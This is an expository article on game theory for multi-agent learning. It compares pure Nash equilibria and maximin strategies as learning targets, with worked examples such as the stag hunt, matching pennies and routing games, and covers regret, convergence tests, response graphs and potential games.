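# Pure Nash equilibria and maximin strategies as targets of multi-agent learning

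## Pure Nash equilibria, maximin strategies and learning rules

Multi-agent learning is the study of agents that improve their behaviour through experience while other agents, whose choices affect the results, do the same. Vidal's *Learning in Multiagent Systems* includes the examples of programs that bid against each other in an auction and two robots on a collision course that must each decide whether to swerve. A program that learns alone usually works from a fixed set of examples whose right answers stay the same. When other agents are also learning, the right answer can change, because how good an action is depends on what the others currently do. Researchers use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on several parties, to define where this process should end.

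A pure Nash equilibrium is a combination of definite actions, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing only its own action. An agent's maximin strategy is the strategy with the best worst-case payoff over everything the other agents might do. An agent can compute its maximin strategy from its own payoffs alone, but whether a combination of actions is an equilibrium depends on everyone's payoffs. Some games have no pure equilibrium.

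### Games and equilibria

A normal-form game has a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff function uᵢ for each player i. The players choose their actions simultaneously. Their choices form an action profile a = (a₁, …, aₙ), and player i receives the payoff uᵢ(a). We also write this payoff as uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), where a₋ᵢ denotes the actions of all players except i.

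This format covers chess in principle, even though chess players move many times and react to each other. Raghavan, in *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, treats a complete plan for the whole game as a single action, which turns any game with finitely many moves into one simultaneous choice between plans. The resulting payoff table is enormous and omits some information about the original game.

An action is a best response to a₋ᵢ if no other action of player i earns more against a₋ᵢ. A pure Nash equilibrium is an action profile a* in which every player's action is a best response to the rest:

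uᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ*) for every player i and every action b of that player.

The equilibrium is strict if the inequality is strict whenever b differs from aᵢ*, so that any player who deviates alone ends up worse off.

Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy xᵢ is a probability distribution over player i's own actions, and when the players draw their actions independently, player i's expected payoff is

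uᵢ(x) = the sum over all profiles a of uᵢ(a) · x₁(a₁) · … · xₙ(aₙ).

A mixed Nash equilibrium satisfies the same condition as a pure one, with expected payoffs in place of payoffs. The expected payoff of a mixture is a weighted average of the expected payoffs of its actions, so no mixture can beat the best single action, and it is enough to check deviations to single actions. For the same reason, all actions that a player uses with positive probability in equilibrium must have the same expected payoff, since otherwise the player would gain by dropping the worse ones. A player who randomises in equilibrium is therefore indifferent between several actions, so a strict equilibrium is always pure.

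The stag hunt has equilibria of both kinds. Two hunters separately choose to hunt a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or a hare, which one can catch alone. The row hunter's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

(Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare) are both strict equilibria. A hunter who switches alone from (Stag, Stag) gets 3 instead of 4, and one who switches alone from (Hare, Hare) gets 0 instead of 2. The other two profiles are not equilibria, because the hunter who gets 0 would get 2 by switching to Hare.

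If the other hunter chooses Stag with probability p, Stag earns 4p on average and Hare earns 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. These are equal at p = 2/3, so there is a mixed equilibrium in which both hunters choose Stag with probability 2/3, and each has an expected payoff of 8/3. If the other hunter's probability rises even slightly above 2/3, Stag becomes the only best response, and if it falls slightly below, Hare does.

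### Why a pure equilibrium can be missing

In matching pennies, each of two players shows heads or tails. The row player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, and the column player's payoff is the opposite.

| Row player's payoff | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1 | −1 |
| **Tails** | −1 | 1 |

From (Heads, Heads), the column player gains by switching to tails. The row player then gains by switching to tails, the column player by switching back to heads, and the row player by switching back to heads, which returns them to (Heads, Heads). One player gains by switching in each of the four profiles, so the game has no pure equilibrium, but it does have a mixed one. If the column player shows heads with probability q, the row player's expected payoff is 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails, and these are equal at q = 1/2. The same calculation for the column player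 shows that the row player also shows heads with probability 1/2 in equilibrium.

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies, which is why one exists here. Nash says that one combination of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the second. The set of combinations that counter a given one is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, and it varies continuously enough with the given combination for Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to apply. By that theorem, some combination counters itself, so it is an equilibrium.

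The set of pure action profiles is not convex. In matching pennies it consists of four separate points, and best responses can cycle through them without reaching an equilibrium. If the players can randomise, the set becomes a full square with the equilibrium at its centre, where each player chooses heads and tails with equal probability.

### What a player can guarantee

The pure maximin value is the largest payoff that a player can guarantee with one fixed action:

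pure maximin value of player i = max over aᵢ of min over a₋ᵢ of uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

The mixed maximin value lets the player randomise while the others still do their worst:

mixed maximin value of player i = max over xᵢ of min over a₋ᵢ of uᵢ(xᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

To compute the mixed maximin value, we again need only take the minimum over the other players' pure actions, because a mixture of actions does no more harm than the worst action in it. The mixed value is never below the pure one, because a pure strategy is a mixed strategy that puts probability 1 on one action.

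Unlike a pure equilibrium, a maximin strategy always exists in a finite game. A pure maximin strategy is an action whose smallest payoff is at least as large as that of any other action, and one exists because the player has finitely many actions. For mixed strategies, the guaranteed payoff is the minimum of finitely many linear functions of the probabilities. This minimum is continuous, so it reaches its maximum on the closed and bounded set of mixed strategies. A player's maximin strategy does not depend on the other players' payoffs, so a cycle of best responses cannot prevent it from existing.

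In the stag hunt, Stag guarantees 0 and Hare guarantees 2, so Hare is the pure maximin action, with value 2. Randomising does not raise this value, because a hunter who chooses Stag with probability x expects 3 + x against Stag and 2 − 2x against Hare. The second is always smaller, and it is largest at x = 0. In matching pennies either action can lose, so the pure maximin value is −1. A player who shows heads with probability x expects 2x − 1 against heads and 1 − 2x against tails. The smaller of these is largest at x = 1/2, where it is 0, so randomising raises the guaranteed expected payoff by 1.

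A player who uses an equilibrium strategy is not guaranteed the equilibrium payoff. In the mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt, each hunter expects 8/3, but a hunter who chooses Stag with probability 2/3 expects only 2/3 if the other chooses Hare. Maximin play has long been criticized as too defensive, and Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, records this criticism for two-player zero-sum games. The criticism is much stronger in the stag hunt, where neither hunter has a reason to hurt the other, and two hunters who both play maximin get 2 each when they could have had 4 each.

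### Zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

A two-player game is zero-sum if the two payoffs always add up to zero. A single matrix is then enough to describe it, with entry a(i, j) going from the column player to the row player when they choose row i and column j. A pure Nash equilibrium of such a game also goes by the name of saddle point: an entry that is the smallest in its row and the largest in its column. The matrix

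| Row player's payoff | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 1 |
| **Bottom** | −1 | −0.5 |

has one at (Top, Left). The smallest entries of the rows are 0 and −1, so the pure maximin value is 0. The largest entries of the columns are 0 and 1, so the column player can hold the loss to 0 by choosing Left. The saddle point is strict, because the row player would fall to −1 by moving and the column player would pay 1. A row player who chooses Top with probability x expects x − 1 against Left and 1.5x − 0.5 against Right. The first is the smaller for every x between 0 and 1 and peaks at x = 1, so the mixed maximin value is 0 as well. Top beats Bottom in both columns, and Left costs the column player less than Right in both rows, so this game has no other equilibrium.

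John von Neumann began from the same pair of guarantees in the paper that founded the subject, von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*. As Kjeldsen reconstructs the reasoning, he asked what each player could be sure of if the opponent knew the choice in advance. The row player can be sure of the max-min of the matrix, and the column player can keep the row player down to the min-max. Where the two numbers agree, the game is solved. Where they differ, von Neumann let each player set probabilities and draw the action from an urn, and he proved that the numbers then always agree:

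max over x of min over y of h(x, y) = min over y of max over x of h(x, y),

where h(x, y) is the sum over i and j of a(i, j) · x(i) · y(j), the row player's expected payoff. This is the minimax theorem, and the common number is the value of the game. It equals the row player's mixed maximin value, and a pair of mixed strategies is an equilibrium exactly when both are maximin strategies. All equilibria of a zero-sum game therefore pay the same. Nash pointed out that this fails in general, and the stag hunt, with equilibria that pay 4, 8/3 and 2, is a case in point.

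Raghavan gives a small game in which the two players' pure guarantees and the value in mixed strategies all differ. One player picks a card numbered 1, 2 or 3. The other guesses, hears "high" or "low" after each wrong guess, and pays the first player the number of guesses used. Any fixed card might be guessed on the first try, so the pure maximin value is 1. A guesser who always starts with 2 never needs more than two guesses, and no fixed plan does better in the worst case, so the guesser's pure guarantee is 2. The value of the game is 9/5. The first player guarantees it by choosing cards 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5. The guesser guarantees it by starting with 2 with probability 3/5, and otherwise starting at one end and guessing the other end next.

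### When the pure maximin value falls short of the value

For a given matrix, let P be the row player's pure maximin value, V the value of the game, and Q the lowest payoff the column player can hold the row player to by playing a single column. In the card game, P = 1, V = 9/5 and Q = 2. The order P ≤ V ≤ Q holds in every zero-sum game, because each player can do at least as well with mixed strategies as with pure ones.

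If the game has a pure equilibrium at row r and column c, then a(r, c) is the smallest entry in its row and the largest in its column. Because it is the smallest in its row, the row player can guarantee it, so P ≥ a(r, c). Because it is the largest in its column, Q ≤ a(r, c). Since P ≤ V ≤ Q, all three equal a(r, c), so the pure maximin value P is the value V of the game.

Now suppose that P = Q. Some row r has smallest entry P, and some column c has largest entry Q. The entry where they meet is at least P and at most Q, so it equals both and is a saddle point. A game without a pure equilibrium therefore has P strictly below Q.

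The pure maximin value P can equal the value V even in a game without a pure equilibrium. In the matrix with rows (0, 0), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the first row guarantees 0, and a column player who tosses a fair coin holds every row to an expected payoff of 0, so P = V = 0. No cell is a saddle point, because the row player gains by switching wherever the payoff is 0 or −1, and the column player gains by switching wherever it is 1. This contradicts the claim in *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2026) that P is strictly below V in every game without a pure equilibrium. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) states that P = V exactly when the row player has a pure optimal strategy, which is true of every game with a pure equilibrium and some others.

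If the game has no saddle point, the strict inequality P < V does hold when some row that attains P has only one smallest entry. Suppose instead that P = V, and let r be such a row. By the minimax theorem, the column player has a mixed strategy that holds every row to at most V. Every entry of row r is at least V, so this strategy can use only columns where row r pays exactly V. There is only one such column, so the strategy always plays it. That column and r form a saddle point, which contradicts the assumption that the game has none.

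In two-by-two games the inequality needs no such condition. It could fail only if a row had two entries equal to V. If neither were a saddle point, both entries in the other row would exceed V, so the value would also exceed V, a contradiction. Matching pennies, with P = −1 and V = 0, is thus the normal case. Ties are rare when payoffs are measured, but common in games scored as win, lose or draw.

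### Learning rules, regret and information

A dynamic is a rule that turns what each player has observed into that player's next action or mixed strategy. Fictitious play is one of the oldest. Each player counts how often the other has chosen each action and plays a best response to those frequencies. A hunter who has seen Stag in 7 of 10 rounds expects a payoff of 2.8 from Stag and 2.7 from Hare, and so chooses Stag. After seeing Stag in only 6 of 10 rounds, the hunter would expect 2.4 and 2.6, and would choose Hare. The strategies in use may keep changing while their average settles, so whether a dynamic has converged depends on which of the two is meant.

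External regret measures how well a player has learned without asking where play ends up. It is the amount by which the best single action in hindsight would have beaten the actions actually played. If the player chose xₜ and the others chose yₜ in round t, then after T rounds

R(T) = max over b of the sum over t from 1 to T of [u(b, yₜ) − u(xₜ, yₜ)],

with an expected value in front where the play is random. A hunter who chased hares for 10 rounds, while the other hunted stag in 7 of them, earned 7 · 3 + 3 · 2 = 27. Stag every time would have earned 28, so the external regret is 1. The comparison keeps the other's actions as they were. A partner who saw ten stag hunts in a row might have joined in every time, for a total of 40, and external regret takes no account of that.

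Under a no-regret rule, average regret R(T)/T shrinks to zero whatever the others do. The standard family is follow the regularized leader (FTRL), which plays a smoothed best response to the total payoffs each action would have earned so far. Against any record of the others' play, the mixed maximin strategy would have averaged at least the mixed maximin value, and the best single action does at least as well as any mixture. The learner's average payoff is therefore at least the mixed maximin value minus R(T)/T, which secures the mixed maximin value in the long run. Low regret does not similarly guarantee reaching a pure equilibrium, and some games, such as matching pennies, have none.

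The learning rules a player can use depend on what the player knows and sees. Suppose one hunter chooses Stag while the other, who picks Stag or Hare with equal probability, happens to pick Hare. The first hunter receives a payoff of 0.

| Information | Own payoffs known in advance | What the hunter observes |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff function and others' actions | yes | "Hare" |
| Gradient feedback | no | Stag averages 2 and Hare averages 2.5 against the other's mixture |
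| Noisy payoff and others' actions | no | "Hare", and a payoff of 0.3 |
| Own payoff only | no | 0 |
| Noisy payoff only | no | 0.3 |

With the payoff function, the hunter can calculate that Hare would have yielded 2, and can do the same for every action after every round. Game theorists call a dynamic uncoupled if it uses the history of play and the player's own payoff function, but not other players' payoff functions. A completely uncoupled dynamic uses only the player's own past actions and payoffs. A hunter with only this information must try Hare to learn anything about it, and even then cannot tell whether a change in payoff came from their own action or the other hunter's.

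According to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (2026), gradient feedback may be too much to expect in many applications, since players often see only a noisy reward for the action they took. Ito and colleagues call this bandit feedback informed when the player also sees the opponent's action, and uninformed otherwise. Zhang studied a player who faces an arbitrary opponent in an unknown zero-sum game, and measured how far the player's total reward over T rounds falls short of T times the game's value. If the player sees the opponent's actions, there is an algorithm whose shortfall grows no faster than (log T)² in any fixed game. Otherwise, no algorithm can keep the shortfall below the order of √T in every game, even among two-by-two games.

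## Choosing the target and the test for having reached it

Learning reaches a pure Nash equilibrium only if every player settles on their part of it, whereas a player can use a maximin strategy whether or not the others settle. The better target therefore depends on which players' learning one controls and how far the players' interests agree. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, argued that research on multi-agent learning has several distinct agendas that researchers should separate.

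### A joint outcome or a guarantee for one player

*Competitive Safety Analysis* (Tennenholtz, 2011) studies a network problem in which both targets are easy to compute. Two senders each choose one of two lines for a message. Suppose a message is worth 10 on the fast line and 8 on the slow one, and each sender gets half the value if both choose the same line.

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | 5, 5 | 10, 8 |
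| **Slow** | 8, 10 | 4, 4 |

If one operator runs both senders, a pure equilibrium is the natural target. The two pure equilibria each put one sender on each line and have payoffs of 10 and 8. Neither sender gains by switching lines alone, so either equilibrium holds even if each sender later maximizes its own payoff.

If the operator runs only one sender and knows nothing about the other, choosing Fast yields 5 when the other sender also chooses Fast. Choosing Fast with probability 4/9 yields 6⅔ on average whatever the other sender does. This is the sender's mixed maximin value, and Tennenholtz shows that it equals the payoff in the mixed equilibrium, where both senders choose Fast with probability 2/3. The equilibrium strategy guarantees an average of only 6, its payoff against a sender who always chooses Fast. Tennenholtz prefers guarantees because machines fail and other agents may not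 play their part of an equilibrium. However, both senders would get more than 6⅔ in either pure equilibrium.

The loss can stay small in larger networks. Tennenholtz considers many senders who share two lines, where the slow line is at least half as good as the fast one. As the number of senders grows, each can guarantee at least 8/9 of the equilibrium payoff by randomising between the lines in fixed proportions.

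When all players receive the same payoff, the profile with the highest payoff is always a pure equilibrium, so a team can aim for it. This is harder when the players' interests are only partly aligned and the partner is unknown. In the stag hunt, a hunter who aims for (Stag, Stag) gets 0 if the other aims for (Hare, Hare), although Hare would have guaranteed 2. Maximin strategies do not have this problem, because any combination of them gives each player at least the payoff they can guarantee themselves.

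An opponent who only wants to do harm makes the game zero-sum, whatever the stated payoffs are. With two players, there is then no need to choose between the targets, because equilibrium strategies and maximin strategies are the same by the minimax theorem.

Sometimes both targets lead to the same poor outcome. In the traveller's dilemma, two travellers each name a claim between 2 and 100. Both receive the lower claim, with a bonus of 2 for the lower claimant and a penalty of 2 for the higher one. The only equilibrium is for both to claim 2, which is also the maximin claim because any higher claim earns 0 against a claim of 2. If both claimed 100, each would receive 100. Ismail (2014) reports in *Maximin equilibrium* that, in experiments by Goeree and Holt, 80% of subjects made the equilibrium claim when the bonus was large, and about the same share made the highest claim when it was small.

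### When an equilibrium pays no more than the guarantee

Tennenholtz credits Robert Aumann with a game in which a player has little reason to use the equilibrium strategy even though the equilibrium is unique.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

In every cell, one of the players gains by switching, so the game has no pure equilibrium. If the column player chooses Left with probability q, the row player's expected payoff is 4 − 2q from Top and 6q from Bottom. These are equal at q = 1/2, where both are 3. By the same calculation for the column player, the row player chooses Top with probability 1/2 in equilibrium, and the column player's expected payoff is also 3.

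A row player who chooses Top with probability p has an expected payoff of 6 − 4p against Left and 4p against Right. The smaller of these is largest at p = 3/4, where both equal 3. Choosing p = 3/4 therefore guarantees the row player the equilibrium payoff in expectation, whatever the column player does. The equilibrium strategy, p = 1/2, yields 4 against Left but only 2 against Right.

The row player's maximin value and equilibrium payoff agree here because the column player's equilibrium mixture happens to minimize the most the row player can get. Both rows give the row player 3 against it, so no strategy can do better. Tennenholtz proves that the two values agree in every two-by-two game where the maximin strategy mixes both actions, no action dominates another, and a player's two actions never give that player the same payoff against a fixed action of the opponent. They can differ when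 the maximin strategy is pure. In Tennenholtz's example, the row player's payoffs are (100, 40) in the first row and (60, 50) in the second. The second row guarantees 50, but the row player's expected payoff in the only equilibrium is 52.

Game theorists call a game unprofitable if equilibrium gives each player exactly the payoff they could have guaranteed themselves. Aumann wrote in 1985 that in such games "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies". Aumann and Maschler had already leaned towards maximin in these games in *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* (1972). But a pair of maximin strategies need not be stable. In the game above, a column player who knows that the row player chooses Top with probability 3/4 will choose Left, which has an expected payoff of 4.5, over Right, which has 2.5. A row player who foresees this can get 6 from Bottom instead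 of 3. Maximin is the safer choice for a player who cannot predict the opponent, but two learners who adapt to each other would move away from it.

### Maximin play in positive-sum games

Economists have long had an argument that cautious rules should die out. Armen Alchian (1950) and Milton Friedman (1953) reasoned that a firm must act as if it maximised profit to survive competition. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, dispute that this counts against maximin play in positive-sum games, where both players can gain at once. Seven (2026), in *Maximin vs Nash*, sets out their main example:

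| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 7, 7 | 9, 4 | 0, 8 |
| **y** | 4, 9 | 8, 8 | 7, 4 |
| **z** | 8, 0 | 4, 7 | 3, 3 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose x, y and z with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and each has an expected payoff of 5.75. The maximin strategy chooses y with probability 5/8 and z with probability 3/8, and guarantees an expected payoff of 5.5. Two maximin players expect 6.125 each. When a maximin player meets an equilibrium player, the maximin player expects 5.75 and the equilibrium player 5.625. If members of a population meet at random and a share s plays maximin while the rest play the equilibrium strategy, maximin players average 5.75 + 0.375s and equilibrium players 5.75 − 0.125s, so maximin players do better at every positive share.

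This comparison allows only two fixed rules. A player who always chooses y earns 7.625 on average against a maximin player, so a learner free to choose any action would abandon maximin. Hargreaves Heap and Seven treat the rules as built into the players, which suits their reply to Alchian and Friedman but does not describe agents that adapt.

Their first theorem uses strategic equivalence. Two games are strategically equivalent if they differ only in bonuses that depend on the other player's action. Such bonuses don't change which of a player's own actions is best, so the equilibria stay the same. For any equilibrium of any finite two-player game, Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct a strategically equivalent game in which that equilibrium gives the same payoffs as before and every maximin strategy guarantees a player their equilibrium payoff. For each player, they take a pure best response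 to the opponent's equilibrium strategy and choose the bonuses so that it gives the equilibrium payoff against every action of the opponent.

For (Stag, Stag) in the stag hunt, this means giving each hunter 4 extra whenever the other chooses Hare:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 4, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 4 | 6, 6 |

Stag now guarantees a payoff of 4, so it replaces Hare as the maximin action, but the best responses are unchanged. Two maximin players do as well as in the (Stag, Stag) equilibrium but worse than in (Hare, Hare), where each player now gets 6.

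*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) studies smoothed best-response dynamics that depend only on how a player's own actions compare in payoff, and so behave identically in strategically equivalent games. The two stag hunts are strategically equivalent but have different maximin actions, so no dynamic of this kind can find the maximin action in both by playing against the other hunter. To find the maximin strategy of a general game, a player has to solve the zero-sum game in which an imagined opponent receives the negative of the player's payoffs.

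Maximin play can also give both players more than every equilibrium does, as in the three-action example. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that this advantage can survive all sufficiently small changes in payoffs exactly when both players have at least two actions and one has at least three. It never occurs in two-by-two games. An equilibrium can also be better for both players than every pair of maximin strategies, and this ranking can survive small payoff changes with only two actions per player.

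In one of their economic examples, both players do better with maximin strategies than in equilibrium. Each player divides an endowment between arms and production, and the two share total production in proportion to their arms. In equilibrium, each spends half the endowment on arms and ends up with 50% of an endowment. Maximin players spend about 41% on arms, which leaves more production to share, and each ends up with about 59%.

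The theorems show that equilibrium play is not always better, but not how often each target gives the better outcome. Hargreaves Heap and Seven also counted outcomes in all 60,480 distinct symmetric games with three actions and payoffs ranked from 1 to 9, using pure strategies only. One third of these games have exactly one pure equilibrium. In those games, maximin play coincides with the equilibrium in 72.72% of cases, is worse for both players in 23.42% and is better for both in 3.86%. So when the two targets differ in these games, the equilibrium is better about six times as often as maximin play.

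### Deviation gain and the duality gap

Once there is a target, one needs a measure of how close play has come to it. A player's deviation gain is the amount the player would add by switching alone to a best response:

gain of player i at x = max over b of uᵢ(b, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x).

A profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. A pure profile is easy to check if the payoffs are known. A game with ten players who have five actions each has 9,765,625 pure profiles, but checking one of them means trying only 40 unilateral switches.

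In a two-player zero-sum game, the two players' gains add up to the duality gap. The current payoff cancels out of the sum, which leaves

gap(x, y) = max over x′ of h(x′, y) − min over y′ of h(x, y′).

Suppose that in matching pennies the row player plays heads with probability 0.9 and the column player plays heads with probability 0.5. The row player expects 0 from either action, so the first term is 0. The column player's best response is tails, which leaves the row player with 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The gap is 0 − (−0.8) = 0.8.

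The gap also measures how far the two strategies are from maximin. If V is the value of the game, the gap is the sum of the column player's shortfall, max h(x′, y) − V, and the row player's shortfall, V − min h(x, y′). Neither can be negative. In this example the column player has no shortfall, and the row player's is 0.8, because its strategy guarantees −0.8 in a game whose value is 0. Someone who trains only the row player needs only the row player's shortfall, which does not depend on the column player's current strategy.

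A small gain or gap means little without the range of payoffs in the game, because its size depends on the units of payoff. It also does not show that play is near a pure equilibrium. If both hunters in the stag hunt choose Stag with probability 0.9, each could gain 0.07 by deviating. At probability 0.65 the gain is only 0.0325, because play is close to the mixed equilibrium at 2/3. A test for a pure equilibrium must therefore also check that each player puts nearly all probability on one action. In large games, a search may miss the best response, and the measured gap is then smaller than the true one.

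### Different ways to converge

The strictest test for a pure equilibrium is that, with probability 1, there is some round after which the players choose the same equilibrium profile forever. Because players who never stop experimenting fail this test, many theorems show only that play is at an equilibrium in nearly all rounds.

The other tests concern strategies. Play converges in the last iterate if the current mixed strategies approach an equilibrium, and in the average iterate if their averages over all rounds do. Actions need not settle in either case. At the equilibrium of matching pennies, for example, both players keep choosing heads or tails with equal probability, so their actions keep changing.

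The average can converge while the current strategies stay away from equilibrium. Suppose that the players in matching pennies repeat the following four rounds, with each in turn moving towards a better response:

| Round | Row: probability of heads | Column: probability of heads | Gap of current strategies | Gap of averages so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
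| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |

From round 100 on, the gap of the average strategies never exceeds 0.016, but the gap of the current strategies is 0.8 in every round. If training stopped, a good opponent could exploit the latest strategies, whereas the average strategies would be almost safe. The learner benefits from the averages only if it stores and plays them.

Outside zero-sum games, even players' average strategies can be misleading. Suppose two hunters repeatedly cycle through (Stag, Stag), (Stag, Hare) and (Hare, Stag). Each chooses Stag in two thirds of the rounds, as in the mixed equilibrium. But the first hunter receives 4, 0 and 3, an average of 7/3, while the equilibrium pays 8/3. The payoffs differ because the hunters' choices are correlated, which can't be seen from each hunter's average strategy alone.

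We can compare the matching pennies cycle with two hunters who independently choose Stag with probability 0.99 in every round. They are at (Stag, Stag) in 98% of rounds, and each could gain only 0.0097 by deviating.

| Test | Matching pennies cycle | Experimenting hunters |
|---|---|---|
| Play settles for good at a pure equilibrium | no | no |
| Play is at a pure equilibrium in nearly all rounds | no | yes, in 98% |
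| Average iterate reaches an equilibrium | yes | within 0.01 |
| Last iterate reaches an equilibrium | no | within 0.01 |

Stability describes what a dynamic does near an equilibrium, so a single run cannot establish it. An equilibrium is stable if play that starts close enough to it remains close, and attracting if play that starts close enough converges to it. A point with both properties is asymptotically stable, and one that is stable but not attracting is neutrally stable. Both properties are local, so in the stag hunt, (Stag, Stag) can attract hunters who start near it even if those who start near (Hare, Hare) go there instead.

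### Why theorems can seem to conflict

One well-known result is that the average strategies of no-regret learners in a two-player zero-sum game approach equilibrium. Another, which So and Ma summarise, is that for certain classes of learning dynamics an equilibrium is asymptotically stable, meaning that current strategies return to it after a small disturbance, if and only if it is strict. Matching pennies has no strict equilibrium, so average strategies can approach equilibrium in the same run in which current strategies fail to return to it, as the four-round cycle illustrates.

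Two results by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell are also compatible, although they seem to disagree. In 2003 they showed that no uncoupled dynamic can make all Nash equilibria asymptotically stable. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006) shows that uncoupled players can almost surely reach a pure equilibrium whenever the game has one, if they experiment at random and remember the last two rounds. The later result covers only pure equilibria, allows random search, and requires only that play eventually reaches equilibrium, so the players may wander far from it before then.

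Also, an almost sure convergence theorem may guarantee only that the wait is finite, without bounding its length. If the ten-player game had a single pure equilibrium and the players chose a profile uniformly at random each round, they would need 9,765,625 rounds on average to find it. A theorem with a rate, such as a bound on the duality gap after T rounds, lets us calculate how long a learner must run.

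## Checking whether a game has pure equilibria that simple learning can reach

Players who try action profiles at random may need millions of rounds to find a pure equilibrium. Players who improve their own payoffs one step at a time can be much faster, but only if the game has a pure equilibrium and improving moves lead to it. One can check both conditions by drawing the game as a graph.

### Response graphs

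In the best-response graph, each point is an action profile. An arrow runs from one profile to another if one player can make the move by switching to a best response to the others' actions, and the switch strictly raises that player's payoff. The better-response graph also has an arrow for every other switch that strictly raises the switching player's payoff. If every player has only two actions, the graphs are identical, because any improving switch is then a switch to the best response.

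In either graph, a profile is a pure Nash equilibrium exactly when no arrow leaves it. If a player can gain by deviating, an arrow leads to that player's best response, and if nobody can gain, there is no arrow to draw. Such an equilibrium need not be strict. Milchtaich (2026), in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, notes that if the graph also has arrows between equally good best responses, the profiles without outgoing arrows are exactly the strict equilibria. In a generic game, where no player is indifferent between two of their own actions against the same actions of the others, every pure equilibrium is strict.

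In the stag hunt, (Stag, Hare) and (Hare, Stag) each have one arrow to each of the two pure equilibria. In matching pennies, the four arrows form a cycle.

*On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games* (Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira, 2011) gives a three-player example from internet routing. Three routers send traffic to the same destination, either directly (D) or through a neighbour (N). Router 1's neighbour is 3, router 2's is 1 and router 3's is 2. Each router most prefers a path through both other routers (payoff 3), then the direct path (2), then a path through one other router (1), and least prefers that its traffic never arrives (0). The graph is as follows, where NDD means that only router 1 uses its neighbour.

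| Profile | Payoffs | Outgoing arrows |
|---|---|---|
| DDD | 2, 2, 2 | none |
| NDD | 1, 2, 2 | to DDD (router 1 moves), to NND (router 2) |
| NND | 1, 3, 2 | to DND (router 1) |
| DND | 2, 1, 2 | to DDD (router 2), to DNN (router 3) |
| DNN | 2, 1, 3 | to DDN (router 2) |
| DDN | 2, 2, 1 | to DDD (router 3), to NDN (router 1) |
| NDN | 3, 2, 1 | to NDD (router 3) |
| NNN | 0, 0, 0 | to DNN (router 1), to NDN (router 2), to NND (router 3) |

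The eight profiles can be drawn as the corners of a cube, with DDD and NNN at opposite corners. All three edges at DDD point towards it, and all three at NNN point away from it. The other six corners form a ring whose edges all run in the same direction, so DDD is the only pure equilibrium. If the routers start at NDD and always move in the order 2, 1, 3, they go round the ring forever. But at every second corner of the ring, another router could move straight to DDD, so play reaches DDD with probability 1 if each router always has some chance of moving next. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021) gives another three-player game in which a fixed order of moves can trap play in a cycle of four profiles, while a random order always leads to the only equilibrium.

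### Potential games

In some games the order of moves cannot cause such a cycle. An exact potential is a function Φ on the action profiles that changes by the same amount as the payoff of any player who switches alone:

uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a) = Φ(b, a₋ᵢ) − Φ(a) for every player i, every profile a and every action b of that player.

Games with such a function are called potential games, and Monderer and Shapley gave the standard account of them in 1996. The stag hunt is a potential game, with Φ = 1 at (Stag, Stag), 2 at (Hare, Hare) and 0 at the other two profiles. If a hunter switches from Stag to Hare while the other hunts a hare, the hunter gains 2 and Φ also rises by 2. The potential is higher at (Hare, Hare) although both hunters earn less there, so it does not measure how well off the players are.

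Suppose the players of a potential game make improving moves one at a time, in any order. Each move raises Φ by as much as it raises the mover's payoff, so no profile can occur twice. Because there are finitely many profiles, the moves must end, and they can end only at a profile where nobody can improve, which is a pure equilibrium. A potential game therefore always has a pure equilibrium, and every sequence of improving moves leads to one. Game theorists call this the finite improvement property.

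The best-known examples are congestion games, which Rosenthal introduced in 1973. Players choose among resources such as roads or network lines, and each user of resource r gets a payoff vᵣ(k) that depends only on the number of players k using it. Rosenthal's potential adds up vᵣ(1) + vᵣ(2) + … + vᵣ(k) for each resource, where k is its current number of users, and then sums over all resources. A player who leaves a resource removes the last term of its sum, which is the payoff the player was getting from it, and a player who joins one adds a new last term, which is the payoff the player will now get from it. When a player switches resources, the potential therefore changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff.

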